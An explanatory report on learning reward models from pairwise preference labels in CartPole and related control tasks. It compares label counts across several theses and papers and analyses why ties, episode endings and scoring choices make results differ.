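# Learning rewards from few preference labels in CartPole and other small control tasks

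## How a reward is learned from pairwise choices in CartPole

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward over time. Somebody has to write the rule that produces the reward. In a video game, the rule can simply use the score. There is no obvious formula for a backflip, but almost anyone can watch two attempts and say which looks more like one.

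In preference-based reward learning, a labeller compares short clips of behaviour two at a time and chooses between them. Researchers fit a small neural network, the reward model, to these choices. It gives every state and action a number, and the agent trains on those numbers as if they were the real reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, brought the method to Atari games and simulated robots, and trained a simulated hopping robot to do backflips from 900 comparisons. The number of comparisons needed matters because human time is the scarce resource. Their hired labellers took 3 to 5 seconds over the average comparison, so 700 comparisons would take between half an hour and an hour.

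Small control tasks are convenient for testing whether a reward can be learned from pairwise choices, because they run quickly and already have a written reward. An experimenter can hide that reward from the agent, train the agent on choices alone, and then use the hidden reward to score the result.

### The task

In CartPole, a cart slides along a frictionless track with a pole hinged on top, and the agent pushes the cart to keep the pole from falling. The standard version is part of Gymnasium, a library of test environments, and follows a problem that Barto, Sutton and Anderson described in 1983. According to its documentation, Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, the agent receives four numbers at every step: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. It must then choose between two actions, pushing the cart left or right with a fixed force.

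An episode is one attempt at the task. Each of the four numbers starts at a random value between −0.05 and 0.05, so the pole begins almost upright and still. The episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12° from vertical, when the centre of the cart passes 2.4 units from the middle of the track, or after 500 steps (200 in the older version).

The reward is +1 for every step, including the last. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, so here it is the number of steps the episode lasts, up to 500. Gymnasium's threshold for success is a return of 475, or 195 in the older version. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "push towards the side the pole is leaning to".

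This reward is +1 per step whether the pole is perfectly straight or at 11° and falling. The difference between those two states shows up only later, in how long the episode lasts.

Several other cart-pole tasks have nearly the same name. The "simple cartpole task" of Christiano and colleagues ran in MuJoCo, a robotics simulator. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses Isaac-Cartpole, from Nvidia's simulator. In *The Role of Feedback Variety in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Makarov (2024) used a modified CartPole in which episodes don't end early, because an early ending can leak information about the reward. The number of labels needed in one of these tasks is at best a rough guide to the number needed in the others.

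### The training loop

Clarke (2019), in *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, an Oxford master's thesis, applies the method to CartPole in detail. With small variations, the procedure there and elsewhere goes like this:

1. Run the current policy and store every state and action. In the first round the policy is untrained, so the pole soon falls.
2. Cut segments out of the stored episodes. A segment is a run of consecutive states and actions. Christiano and colleagues used segments of 1 to 2 seconds; 100 steps is the default in imitation's *Preference Comparisons*, the documentation of a Python library for this kind of training.
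3. Put the segments in pairs. Random pairing is the simplest rule. Christiano and colleagues instead drew ten candidate pairs for each one they meant to label, and kept those on which several separately trained reward models disagreed most.
4. Show each pair to the labeller, who says which segment is better or that they are equal. One such recorded answer is a comparison label.
5. Fit the reward model to all the comparison labels collected so far.
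6. Train the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, feeding it the reward model's output at each step in place of the true reward.
7. Go back to step 1 with the new policy.

The process repeats because a better policy reaches states that the old one never visited. A policy that drops the pole almost immediately produces no segments in which the cart drifts slowly towards the end of the track. When Christiano and colleagues trained agents with all the labels collected at the start, the results were poor. On the video game Pong, some of these agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long rallies.

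Implementations schedule these steps differently. Christiano and colleagues ran policy training, labelling and reward fitting in parallel. Clarke ran them one after another and, in the basic protocol, restarted the policy from scratch each round so that it kept nothing learned from outdated rewards. Makarov describes a final step that trains a new policy on the finished reward model.

Recent papers still follow this outline. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) alternates between updating the reward and updating the policy, and uses a model that reads images and text as the labeller for a simulated robot arm. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) follows the 2017 method of fitting three reward models at once, but it uses 100,000 comparisons, far more than the few labels considered in this report.

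Most of the small-control experiments replace the person at step 4 with a synthetic labeller, a program that adds up a known reward over each segment and picks the segment with the larger sum, or records a tie if the sums are equal. Under CartPole's +1 reward, two segments of the same length always have equal sums, so Clarke had the program use a reward of −1 at failure and 0 otherwise. A synthetic labeller is free to use and labels segments immediately and consistently.

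In the robot tasks of Christiano and colleagues, human labels were between half as efficient as synthetic labels and equally efficient, except on a four-legged robot. Human labels did better there, apparently because the instructions told people to favour an upright posture. A person would therefore probably have to supply more labels than a synthetic labeller, but not always.

*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a newer kind of labeller for Cart Pole, a model that compares two images and picks the one that better achieves the goal of an upright pole. The model can also give a third answer, meaning "unsure" or "no difference". A still image shows the cart's position and the pole's angle but not their velocities, so the model judges without half of the state.

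### From choices to numbers

The labels contain no rewards, only choices, so step 5 needs an assumption that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Add up the reward model's outputs over the steps of segment A and call the sum R(A), the segment return; do the same for B. The model then sets the probability that the labeller prefers A at

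P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))).

The probability that A is preferred depends only on the difference between the two returns. It is 0.5 when the returns are equal and approaches 1 as A's return increases relative to the other. Chess ratings work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other.

Fitting means choosing the network's weights so that these probabilities match the recorded labels. The measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss. Write y = 1 if the labeller chose A, y = 0 if B, and y = 0.5 if the two were equal. The loss for one comparison is then

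loss = −[ y · ln P(A over B) + (1 − y) · ln P(B over A) ],

and training lowers the sum of this over all the labels.

Suppose the reward model gives segment A a return of 3 and segment B a return of 2. The exponentials of these returns are about 20.1 and 7.4, so the predicted probability that the labeller prefers A is 20.1 / 27.5, or 0.73. If the labeller chooses A, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If the labeller chooses B, the loss is −ln 0.27 = 1.31, about four times as much. If the labeller calls the segments equal, the loss is 0.81, halfway between the two, and moving the returns closer together would reduce it.

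Suppose the labeller chose A. The training step pushes the outputs for A's states up and those for B's states down, with a strength set by the 0.27 probability that the model had given to B. Because the return is a plain sum, every step in A gets the same push. If A shows thirty steps of wobbling followed by a neat recovery, each step of wobbling gets as much credit as each step of the recovery. Makarov describes this as the drawback of comparing whole stretches of behaviour, a format that is easiest for the labeller but leaves the algorithm to work out which part earned the preference. The algorithm can tell the wobbling from the recovery only when other labelled segments contain one without the other, which explains much of why labels run out so fast.

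Labellers also make mistakes. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that labellers answer at random 10% of the time. In the example, this lowers the predicted probability only slightly, from 0.73 to 0.71. The effect is larger when the reward model gives the labeller's choice a probability near zero. The adjustment caps the loss from one label at about 3. Without it, that loss can grow without limit, so a single mistake could dominate the fit in a set of thirty labels.

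### What "weak signal" can mean

An agent trained on a handful of labels may do badly because the reward model gives a weak signal. "Weak signal" can refer to any of three measurements, which do not rise and fall together.

Three measures can be used to evaluate a learned reward. The first is held-out accuracy, the share of comparisons kept out of training whose outcome the reward model predicts correctly. Random guessing scores about 50% when there are no ties. The test pairs should come from separate runs. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), for example, tests on 1,770 pairs drawn from 60 trajectories not used for fitting. The second measure is contrast, the difference between the reward model's outputs for a good state (pole upright, cart near the middle) and a bad one (pole at 11° and falling). The third is the true return, the trained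 policy's score under the task's own reward, which is not used in training.

Any of these can be low while the other two are fine. Suppose a reward model for CartPole has an output that falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the pole leans or the cart strays, and a policy trained on it balances well. The model's accuracy will still be near 50% on pairs of segments from that policy if the pole stays within a degree of vertical in both segments and a human labeller, seeing no difference, picks at random. No reward model could do better on those pairs, so the low accuracy does not mean this model is faulty.

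If the same reward model is tested on clearer pairs and all its outputs are divided by 1,000, it still ranks every pair as before, so its accuracy is high. But a 100-step segment of perfect balancing now has a return of 0.1, against 0 for a segment at the very edge of failure, and the predicted probability that the balanced segment is preferred is only 0.52. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the learned rewards to a constant spread before training the policy on them. That step would undo the division completely, so the policy would balance as well as before. Without the rescaling it might not, since deep reinforcement learning is sensitive to the scale of rewards, as Clarke points out.

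The true return can be low even when the other measures look good. Suppose that every failure in the labelled segments was a fallen pole, and that the reward model scores only the pole's tilt. The model is highly accurate on held-out pairs from the same episodes, and it separates upright from leaning poles sharply. But if episodes run for a fixed length, a policy trained on this reward can keep the pole upright while the cart moves past the 2.4 limit and keeps going. The learned reward then stays high to the end of the episode, while the true return is poor.

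Reward-model accuracy and policy performance also diverge in real experiments. *Argumentative Reward Learning* (2022) tests a way of extending a person's labels to further pairs. With 200 human labels, it reports held-out accuracy of about 0.89 both with and without the extension, yet the policy was better with it. In the imitation library's notebook *Learning a Reward Function using Preference Comparisons*, a logged run on the pendulum swing-up task Pendulum ends with 200 comparisons and 95.5% accuracy on the training pairs. The policy then scored −1348 ± 114, where the maximum score is zero. But it had trained on the finished reward for only 1,000 steps, and the notebook recommends 100,000 for a proficient agent, so the score doesn't show whether the reward model was good. Conversely, Clarke found that some runs solved Acrobot, another swing-up task, with a reward model that had not been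 trained at all.

For these reasons, the published label counts for CartPole are hard to interpret. Clarke needed around 30 labels for the policy to reach the official success threshold. Bǎtrîneanu (2022), who also used CartPole in *Exploring the Synergy between Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that learning from preferences takes a large number of queries. Christiano and colleagues used 350, 700 and 1,400 synthetic labels for their cart-pole. These budgets were set for a whole group of robot tasks, and nobody has shown that balancing a pole needs the largest of them. Still, the figures range from about 30 to more than 1,000 for a task with four state variables and two actions. Clarke's count also fell during the thesis, partly because of better settings for the policy's learning algorithm and more frequent testing of the policy, neither of which added information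 to the labels.

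## What the small-control experiments found

In CartPole experiments where the episode ends as soon as the pole falls, agents have learned to balance it from a few dozen comparison labels. Where every episode runs for 500 steps whatever the agent does, agents have often kept dropping the pole even with several hundred labels. All the labels came from synthetic labellers, so human mistakes can't explain the difference.

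Most of this evidence comes from Clarke's master's thesis and three bachelor's theses from Delft University of Technology, none of which was peer reviewed. All four students published their code.

### CartPole with early endings

Clarke used CartPole from OpenAI Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium. Returns in the thesis go up to 200, so this was evidently the older version, in which a return of 195 counts as success. Clarke trained the policy with DQN (deep Q-network), which uses a neural network to estimate how much reward will follow each possible action. The labeller compared segments of equal length by the failure reward (−1 at failure and 0 otherwise). Clarke scored the trained policies with the ordinary reward of +1 per step.

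In the first attempt, Clarke collected up to 150 labels and ran the experiment 40 times. Clarke compared the results with an agent trained on the true reward, which solved the task perfectly, and a policy that pushes left or right at random. Clarke also trained 20 agents on a reward model with random weights and no labels. This random-reward baseline matters most in experiments of this kind, because an agent can sometimes do well on a meaningless reward, as Clarke's did in Acrobot.

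The mean return tended to rise with more labels, so the labels helped. But the rise was uneven, and a reward model trained on more labels sometimes produced a worse agent. Results also varied so much between runs that Clarke needed the 40 repeats to shrink the error bars. Deep reinforcement learning is unstable even with a correct reward, and Clarke left open how much of this unevenness and variation came from that instability and how much from the reward model.

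Clarke then measured how many labels an agent had received when it first reached the success threshold, and varied the procedure to see what changed that number. Most conditions had 20 repeats.

In one change to the usual procedure, Clarke reset the reward model's weights after each batch of labels and retrained it on all the labels together, and agents solved CartPole with fewer labels. Normally, the same network keeps training as new labels arrive. With five labels per round, by the 100th label the first five have been through 20 rounds of fitting and the last five through one. The early labels mostly show an untrained policy dropping the pole, so the network gets the most training on the least important behaviour.

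Clarke also tuned DQN's settings extensively and found that restarting the policy each round helped. A later change affected only how Clarke measured success. At first, Clarke tested each agent once, at the end of its training. Clarke then tested agents several times during training, typically over 100 episodes with no random actions, and the number of labels needed fell substantially again, to around 30.

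That last drop may partly reflect more testing rather than a better reward model. If an agent's score fluctuates during training, more tests give it more chances to score above 195 on one of them, even if its reward model is no better. Keeping the best policy found is fine if someone can identify it, but Clarke used the true reward to do so. Without a true reward to test against, a user might need more than 30 labels or might stop training at the wrong moment.

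A separate experiment also points to a number in the tens. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *ICPL*, a preprint, propose having a large language model write reward functions as computer code, while people pick the best and worst of the resulting videos. To show the benefit, they compared it with three existing methods that fit a reward model to pairwise choices:

- PrefPPO trains the policy with PPO (proximal policy optimization), an algorithm that learns only from the policy's most recent behaviour.
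- PEBBLE uses an algorithm that keeps old experience and reuses it. Each time the reward model changes, PEBBLE recalculates the rewards on everything stored.
- SURF adds unlabelled pairs to PEBBLE. When the reward model is confident which segment of a pair is better, SURF treats that prediction as a label.

The task was Cartpole in IsaacGym, an Nvidia simulator that runs many copies of a task at once. Its state has four variables, as in CartPole, but the action is a single number instead of a choice between two pushes. Yu and colleagues tested each method with 49, 150, 1,500 and 15,000 comparisons. All twelve combinations scored 499, with a standard deviation of zero over five runs. With only 5 comparisons, the same methods failed to train a reasonable reward model. This version of the task therefore needs between 5 and 49 comparisons, at least by their measure of success.

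Their measure is generous because they recorded the score at intervals during training and kept the highest value. A policy that learned to balance and then lost the ability would still score 499. One lucky episode wouldn't be enough, though, because each recorded value is an average over all the parallel copies of the task. The headline score is also the best of the five runs, but the standard deviation is zero, so all five reached it.

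It is less clear how much the reward models had learned. Yu and colleagues had the labeller compare whole episodes of different lengths. In their main experiment, the labeller judged episodes by IsaacGym's standard reward, which carries information at every step. They also tried PrefPPO with labels based only on how long the pole stayed up, and it still scored 499 on Cartpole with every label budget. Under those labels, a reward model that gave every step the same positive number would rank all the pairs correctly. An agent trained on that reward would try to make the episode last, which is all the task requires. They did not run a random-reward baseline, which would have shown how often an agent succeeds without any labels.

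All three methods also began by training the agent to visit as wide a variety of states as it could, before the reward model had enough data to be useful. The first comparisons could then include more than the pole falling over in the usual way. Yu and colleagues added this phase to match earlier work and didn't test Cartpole without it.

On harder tasks in the same experiment, the number of comparisons did matter. In Quadcopter, where a drone must hover near a fixed point and a perfect score is zero, PrefPPO improved from −1.07 with 49 comparisons to −0.25 with 15,000. In Cartpole, every method already reached the maximum score with 49 comparisons, so those results can't show whether one method needs fewer labels than another.

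### Choosing which pairs to label

Labelling random pairs seems wasteful when labels are scarce, so Christiano and colleagues favoured pairs on which several reward models' predictions differed. The results were mixed, and Clarke's main aim was to find out why.

Clarke tried four rules for picking pairs. The one that got most attention is called BALD, for Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement. It works with five reward models that start from different random weights. For a candidate pair, each model gives a probability p that the labeller will prefer the first segment. The uncertainty of a single prediction is its entropy,

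H(p) = −p · ln p − (1 − p) · ln(1 − p),

which is 0 when the model is certain and 0.69 when p is 0.5. BALD scores the pair as

score = H(average of the five p) − average of the five H(p).

Suppose all five models give a probability of 0.5 that the labeller will prefer the first segment. The average is also 0.5, so its entropy and each model's own entropy are both 0.69. The score is 0.69 − 0.69 = 0, and a label would improve the models little. If three models instead give a probability of 1 and two give 0, the average is 0.6, with an entropy of 0.67, while each model's own entropy is 0. The score is then 0.67, and the label will contradict some of the models' predictions.

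In his first attempt with CartPole, Clarke found no significant difference between the four rules, and BALD was no better than random selection. Labelling BALD's top ten pairs at once worked worse than labelling one pair at a time, probably because the top pairs resemble each other and their labels repeat the same information. That comparison used 20 repeats for batches of ten and only 6 for single pairs. Even with one pair at a time, no rule was significantly better than random selection, and a different way of estimating the uncertainty didn't change that.

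A programming error could have produced the same result, so Clarke made a version of the problem in which random selection should fail. In each round, Clarke added 50 copies of one candidate pair to the original 50 pairs. Random selection used about half its labels on that pair and did badly. BALD's performance hardly changed, which suggests that the rule was working and could avoid duplicates.

Clarke argues that CartPole is too easy for the rule to help. A reward model fitted to ten labels estimates its own uncertainty poorly, and by the time those estimates improve, the agent has already solved the task. In support, Clarke cites earlier work on images, where BALD had no advantage over random selection before about the 50th example. Clarke also tested a small grid in which an agent had to reach a goal next to a harmful square. About 95% of the segments from a random agent had a return of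 zero, so random pairs were rarely informative, and the selection rules did beat random selection. That result comes from only three runs, each with a different random seed.

In Isaac-Cartpole, however, *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* found a clear benefit from selecting comparisons. It tested three versions of one algorithm with a synthetic labeller. The version that chose its comparisons by optimal design, a statistical method for picking the measurements that estimate unknown quantities most precisely, performed best and used far fewer comparisons. This doesn't directly contradict Clarke, because the simulator, learning algorithm and selection rule were all different, and nobody has run both rules in the same CartPole task.

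Averaging over more episodes can also make each comparison more reliable. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) describes an algorithm that compares the current policy with a slightly altered copy and moves in the direction of whichever is better. On CartPole-v1, the experiment used 1, 4, 16 or 64 episodes per update. With a single episode each, a better policy can lose to a worse one because it may have had an unlucky starting position. More episodes make this rarer, so the algorithm takes fewer steps in the wrong direction. The experiment varied the number of episodes rather than the number of labels, so it gives no new estimate of how many labels CartPole needs.

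### CartPole with fixed-length episodes

The three Delft students used a version of CartPole in which episodes don't end early. It comes from seals, a library of tasks adapted for reward learning. Every episode has the same length, but agents still get different scores, so the true reward must depend on whether the pole and cart are within their limits. All three students used the imitation library to fit their reward models.

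Makarov tested the widest range of small budgets, from 10 to 500 comparisons. Bǎtrîneanu tested 250, 800 and 1,400. Both trained the policy with PPO, ran five seeds, and included the swing-up task Pendulum, where the best possible score is zero and all others are negative.

| Labels | Thesis | CartPole, out of 500 | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Makarov | 113 ± 87 | −1,030 ± 205 |
| 25 | Makarov | 50 ± 32 | −369 ± 103 |
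| 50 | Makarov | 109 ± 88 | −239 ± 38 |
| 100 | Makarov | 42 ± 8 | −432 ± 150 |
| 200 | Makarov | 144 ± 85 | −309 ± 81 |
| 300 | Makarov | 288 ± 92 | not tested |
| 500 | Makarov | 402 ± 88 | not tested |
| 250 | Bǎtrîneanu | 171 | −449 |
| 800 | Bǎtrîneanu | 162 | −650 |
| 1,400 | Bǎtrîneanu | 208 | −318 |

Makarov's ± figures are standard errors over the five runs. CartPole scores have no visible trend from 10 to 200 labels, and the lowest score came with 100 labels. Scores rise at 300 labels and again at 500, but the average at 500 is still well short of the maximum.

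The large standard errors suggest that one agent succeeded completely while the others failed. One agent with a perfect 500 and four that scored about 11 would produce almost exactly the figures for 50 labels, and one perfect agent and four at about 16 would fit the figures for 10 labels. Makarov doesn't list the individual runs, so this is a reconstruction, but errors this large are hard to get any other way. If it's right, no agent scored near the mean of 109, and a reward model fitted to 10 labels usually produced a useless policy but occasionally a perfect one. The improvement at 300 and 500 labels probably came from a larger share of runs succeeding.

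A random-reward baseline is important here too, because an untrained reward model might also occasionally produce a perfect agent. Makarov ran this baseline only in a small grid task, where it failed, so there is no baseline for the 10-label result in CartPole.

In another control, Makarov used the exact total reward of a single segment as the label, instead of a choice between two segments. With 300 of these labels, all five agents scored 500, so PPO could solve this CartPole from a learned reward. The weaker results with pairwise choices must have come from the choices themselves or from the reward models fitted to them.

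The agent with 1,400 comparisons scored 208 out of a possible 500 on CartPole, or 42% of the maximum, so it had not solved the task. Bǎtrîneanu concluded that it had because 208 is above 195, but 195 is the threshold for the 200-step version, CartPole-v0. The thesis uses that name for the task, but its appendix describes the seals version, which has 500 steps. The experiments must have used the longer version, because agents that began with expert demonstrations averaged up to 425, which would be impossible with a limit of 200.

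The CartPole scores in this thesis are less precise than they look. Bǎtrîneanu gives a 95% confidence interval of ±1.2 around the score for 1,400 comparisons, calculated from a standard deviation averaged over the five runs. That standard deviation seems to measure how much an agent's score varies between test episodes. It doesn't show how much the five agents differ from each other, and Makarov's agents differed greatly on the same task. The drop from 171 to 162 between 250 and 800 comparisons and the rise to 208 may therefore both be due to chance.

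The thesis's title page is dated June 2022, but it cites several works from 2023, including a survey that appeared in December. Makarov's thesis, which had the same two supervisors, is dated June 2024, and 2024 is probably the right year for both.

Ogurlu (2024), in *Decreasing the number of demonstrations required for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used comparisons to improve a reward already partly learned from demonstrations. The demonstrations were recorded episodes of an agent that balanced the pole fairly well, averaging 474 out of 500 with a standard deviation of 64. Ogurlu first learned a reward from them using adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a network to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from the learner's. Ogurlu then added 100 comparisons to a reward learned from 20 demonstrations, and 300 to one learned from 60.

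Adding comparisons made the agents worse. They averaged only about 160 over four seeds, less than agents trained on the demonstrations alone. Ogurlu suspects that the reward learned from the demonstrations was far from the true one and misdirected the later training, but calls the reason unknown. There were no runs with comparisons alone, so we can't tell whether 100 or 300 labels were too few or whether starting from the demonstrations caused the problem. Bǎtrîneanu's results make the second explanation more plausible, since agents trained on 1,400 comparisons alone scored 208, while agents trained first on 1,400 imperfect demonstrations and then on 1,400 comparisons scored only 108.

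### The same budgets on Pendulum

Pendulum is a useful check because its episodes already have a fixed length, so neither thesis needed to adapt it. Both students used the same library and policy algorithm, yet Makarov scored −239 with 50 comparisons, while Bǎtrîneanu scored −318 with 1,400. Even with 25 comparisons, Makarov did better than Bǎtrîneanu did with 250 or 800.

Some of this may be chance, since both students' results varied widely. Bǎtrîneanu's −318 has a standard deviation of 323. But CartPole shows the same pattern. Makarov got 402 from 500 comparisons, while Bǎtrîneanu got 208 from 1,400. Something other than the number of labels must have had a large effect. Makarov trained for 500,000 steps in these tasks, and the two students may have used different training lengths, network settings or schedules for collecting labels. Neither student tested which of these mattered.

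Bǎtrîneanu's Pendulum result is also uncertain. The text gives the agent with 1,400 comparisons a score of −131.8, better than the −140 that some researchers treat as solving the task, but the table of final results lists −317.70 for the same agent. The final results come from 100 test episodes, while the checks during training used 5, so the better figure might be a high point from training. The thesis doesn't explain the discrepancy, and the 100-episode figure is safer to use.

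Makarov's Pendulum scores don't improve steadily either. The best score came from 50 comparisons, and 100 comparisons did worse than 25. Makarov suggests overfitting, poor segments or unstable policy training as possible causes. When each label gave a segment's exact total reward, Pendulum scores improved almost steadily, from −288 with 10 labels to −182 with 200. Policy training therefore can't have been severely unstable, at least with a good reward.

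### Why the label counts differ

The table below sets the five CartPole experiments side by side.

| Experiment | Episodes | What the labeller compared | Training | Labels | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke | End at failure, at most 200 steps | Equal-length segments, by failure reward | DQN, with the reward model refitted from scratch | About 30 after tuning | 20 | Mean return reached 195 during training |
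| Yu and colleagues | End at failure | Whole episodes, by total reward | PPO or an algorithm that reuses old experience, after an exploration phase | 49 to 15,000 | 5 | 499 at the best point in training |
| Makarov | Always 500 steps | Segments, by total reward | PPO | 10 to 500 | 5 | 42 to 402 after training |
| Bǎtrîneanu | Always 500 steps | Segments, by total reward | PPO | 250 to 1,400 | 5 | 162 to 208 after training |
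| Ogurlu | Always 500 steps | Segments, by total reward | Started from a reward and policy learned from demonstrations | 100 and 300 | 4 | About 160 after training |

Part of the gap comes from the scoring. Both Clarke and Yu et al. scored the agent at its best point in training, whereas the Delft students scored the final agent. An agent that balances for a while and then gets worse therefore counts as a success in the first two experiments and a failure in the other three. The scoring method can matter a lot, since more frequent testing alone substantially reduced the label count in Clarke's experiment.

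Episode length also matters, and scores from one version can't be converted into scores from the other. If all five of Bǎtrîneanu's agents had kept the pole up for 208 steps, they would average 208 out of 500, and each would score the maximum of 200 in Clarke's version. If two had scored 500 and three had scored 13, the average would still be 208, but it would be only 88 in Clarke's version.

Early endings are the most obvious possible explanation for the rest of the gap. Both experiments that succeeded with a few dozen labels ended the episode when the pole fell, and all three that struggled did not. Ending early can help even when the reward model is poor, because an agent that earns a positive reward on every step earns more by keeping the pole up longer. If the episode always runs for 500 steps, the agent keeps collecting rewards after the pole falls, so the reward model has to score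 fallen poles lower than upright ones. But the two groups also differ in policy algorithm, tuning and scoring method. No experiment has trained the same learner on the same labels with and without early endings, so it is not known how much of the gap they explain.

The policy algorithm and its tuning could also explain a good deal. Clarke's label count fell after extensive work on DQN, and Yu and colleagues used settings already tuned for IsaacGym. The two Delft students got very different results from PPO, so results can vary widely even with the same algorithm. Still, Makarov got perfect scores from PPO with exact rewards, which shows that PPO can handle 500-step episodes.

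Refitting the reward model from scratch is one of the few differences that someone has tested separately. It helped in Clarke's CartPole, but nobody has tried it in the seals version, so it's unclear how much it would have helped the Delft agents. Clever selection of pairs is an unlikely explanation, since random selection needed no more labels in Clarke's tests.

The choice between segments and whole episodes is harder to judge. Yu and colleagues tried padding short episodes with zeros to a common length and cutting them into segments. They found this ineffective in their tasks and went back to whole episodes, but they give no separate numbers for Cartpole. No one has measured how much their exploration phase contributed in Cartpole either. That phase could be important with 49 labels, because a reward model can't learn from a comparison that never includes a nearly balanced pole.

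## Ties, constant shifts and episode endings

A comparison label ranks two segments only if their returns differ, and in CartPole they often don't. Under the standard reward of +1 per step, every 25-step segment has a return of 25, whether the pole stands straight, wobbles or is about to fall. This includes segments that end in failure, because the last step of an episode also earns +1, according to the Farama Foundation. A synthetic labeller that adds up this reward would record only ties, so Clarke's labeller used the failure reward from Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook.

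Collecting more ties would not have helped. The loss for a tie is lowest, at 0.69, when the reward model gives both segments the same return, so a model that gives every state the same reward fits any number of ties as well as possible. The true reward is also the same in every state, but ties don't show whether it is positive or negative. The sign matters when episodes end as soon as the pole falls, because a positive reward then encourages the agent to keep the pole up, while a negative one encourages the agent to drop it.

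### How many labels rank a pair

Under the failure reward, a segment's return is −1 if it contains a failure and 0 otherwise. It can't contain two failures, because the episode ends at the first.

Let f be the share of segments that contain a failure, and draw two segments at random. The probability that only segment A contains a failure is f(1 − f), and the probability that only segment B does is the same. The share of pairs with different returns is therefore

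f(1 − f) + (1 − f)f = 2f(1 − f).

| Share of segments with a failure (f) | Share of pairs with different returns | Pairs ranked by 100 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 50 |
| 0.25 | 0.38 | 38 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 18 |
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 4 |
| 0.005 | 0.01 | 1 |

Labels lose value as the policy improves, because failures become rarer. Suppose segments are 10 steps long and can start at any step that leaves room for all 10. If the pole falls at step 20, the episode contains 11 possible segments, and only the last one includes the failure. That makes f about 0.09, so 100 labels rank about 17 pairs. If the pole stays up until step 60, there are 51 possible segments, f is about 0.02, and 100 labels rank only 4 pairs. Yet a policy that lasts 60 steps is still far from solving the task. Once every episode reaches the time limit, f is zero and every pair is a tie. (The length of the segments also affects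 f.)

Chance also matters when the budget is small. At f = 0.02, a set of 30 labels contains 1.2 rankings on average and has a 30% chance of containing none. At f = 0.1, the average is about 5. Clarke's agents reached the success threshold with roughly 30 labels, so only a handful of those may have been rankings.

Clarke's procedure probably kept f from falling too far. In each round, Clarke cleared the stored episodes, trained a new policy from scratch and stored its behaviour during training. A new policy drops the pole many times before it learns to balance it, so every round supplied new failures. These failures may partly explain why restarting the policy helped.

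An experimenter could also avoid most ties by pairing each segment that contains a failure with one that doesn't. But this requires knowing in advance which segments contain failures, and in a task without a written reward, the experimenter collects labels to find that out.

Ties can help rank segments that nobody compared directly. If one label ranks segment B above segment C, and another records a tie between A and B, then A should also rank above C. Christiano and colleagues make a similar point about Atari games in which the score rarely changes, so two segments often both scored zero. The ties still gave the reward model significant information because they never made up a large majority of the labels.

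At f = 0.02, however, ties make up a large majority. A reward model with the same output everywhere fits the 96 ties perfectly. Training can move it away from this solution only through the other 4 labels, which are also the only evidence of what a failure looks like.

Clarke measured how rare the informative segments were in two small grid tasks. In the easier grid, the agent only had to reach a goal, and 17% of segments from random behaviour had a return of +1. By the same formula, 100 random pairs would include about 28 that a label can rank. In the harder grid, where choosing pairs by disagreement beat random selection, about 95% of segments had a return of 0, 4% had −1 and 1% had +1. With three possible returns, the share of pairs that differ is one minus the sum of the squared shares:

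1 − (0.95² + 0.04² + 0.01²) = 0.096.

100 labels would rank about 10 pairs, and only about 2 of those pairs would include a segment that reached the goal. From the other roughly 8, the agent could learn what to avoid but not where to go.

### Ties in fixed-length episodes

If episodes continue after the pole falls, a bad policy produces ties of a different kind. Suppose the agent earns +1 for each step within the limits and 0 otherwise, and the pole falls at step 20 of a 500-step episode and stays down. About 96% of the possible 10-step segments then show only a fallen pole. Any two of these segments tie at zero, so only about 8 in 100 random pairs have a preferred segment.

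Human labellers also see these ties. Christiano and colleagues also ran their cart-pole with fixed-length episodes, and in their instructions they warned labellers of "a lot of ties where the pendulum has fallen". Ties become common again once the policy balances well, because both segments then show an upright pole. Most useful comparisons therefore come from the period in between, when the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

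This may help explain why Makarov's CartPole scores showed no clear improvement between 10 and 200 labels. If most of the early comparisons were between two fallen poles, even 200 labels could have contained few rankings. Ties may also be part of why Makarov's agents did better with labels that gave a segment's exact total reward, since such labels separate a fallen pole from an upright one without needing a contrasting segment. But these labels also carry more information in other ways, so the result doesn't show how much of the difficulty came from ties.

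### Ties that a person can break

A synthetic labeller using the failure reward rates a segment with an upright pole and a segment with a pole about to fall as equal, as long as neither includes the failure. A person can see the pole leaning and would probably prefer the segment with the upright one.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge a segment by what it is likely to lead to as well as by what happens in it. In one of their examples, one car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it by the end of the segment, while another scrapes the wall and escapes. Most people would prefer the second segment, even though it has the lower return because only the scrape has been penalised so far.

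To describe such judgements, Knox and colleagues use regret, which measures how far a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. Let V be the highest total reward that an agent could still obtain from a given state. When actions have predictable results,

regret = V(first state) − (segment return + V(last state)).

In CartPole with the failure reward and endless episodes, V is 0 if a perfect controller could still save the pole and −1 if it could not. A segment that starts upright and ends with the pole beyond saving has a return of 0, so its regret is 0 − (0 − 1) = 1. A segment of steady balancing has a regret of 0. Regret therefore ranks the two segments before any failure. A segment that ends with the pole leaning but recoverable still ties with steady balancing, although a person may prefer the straighter pole.

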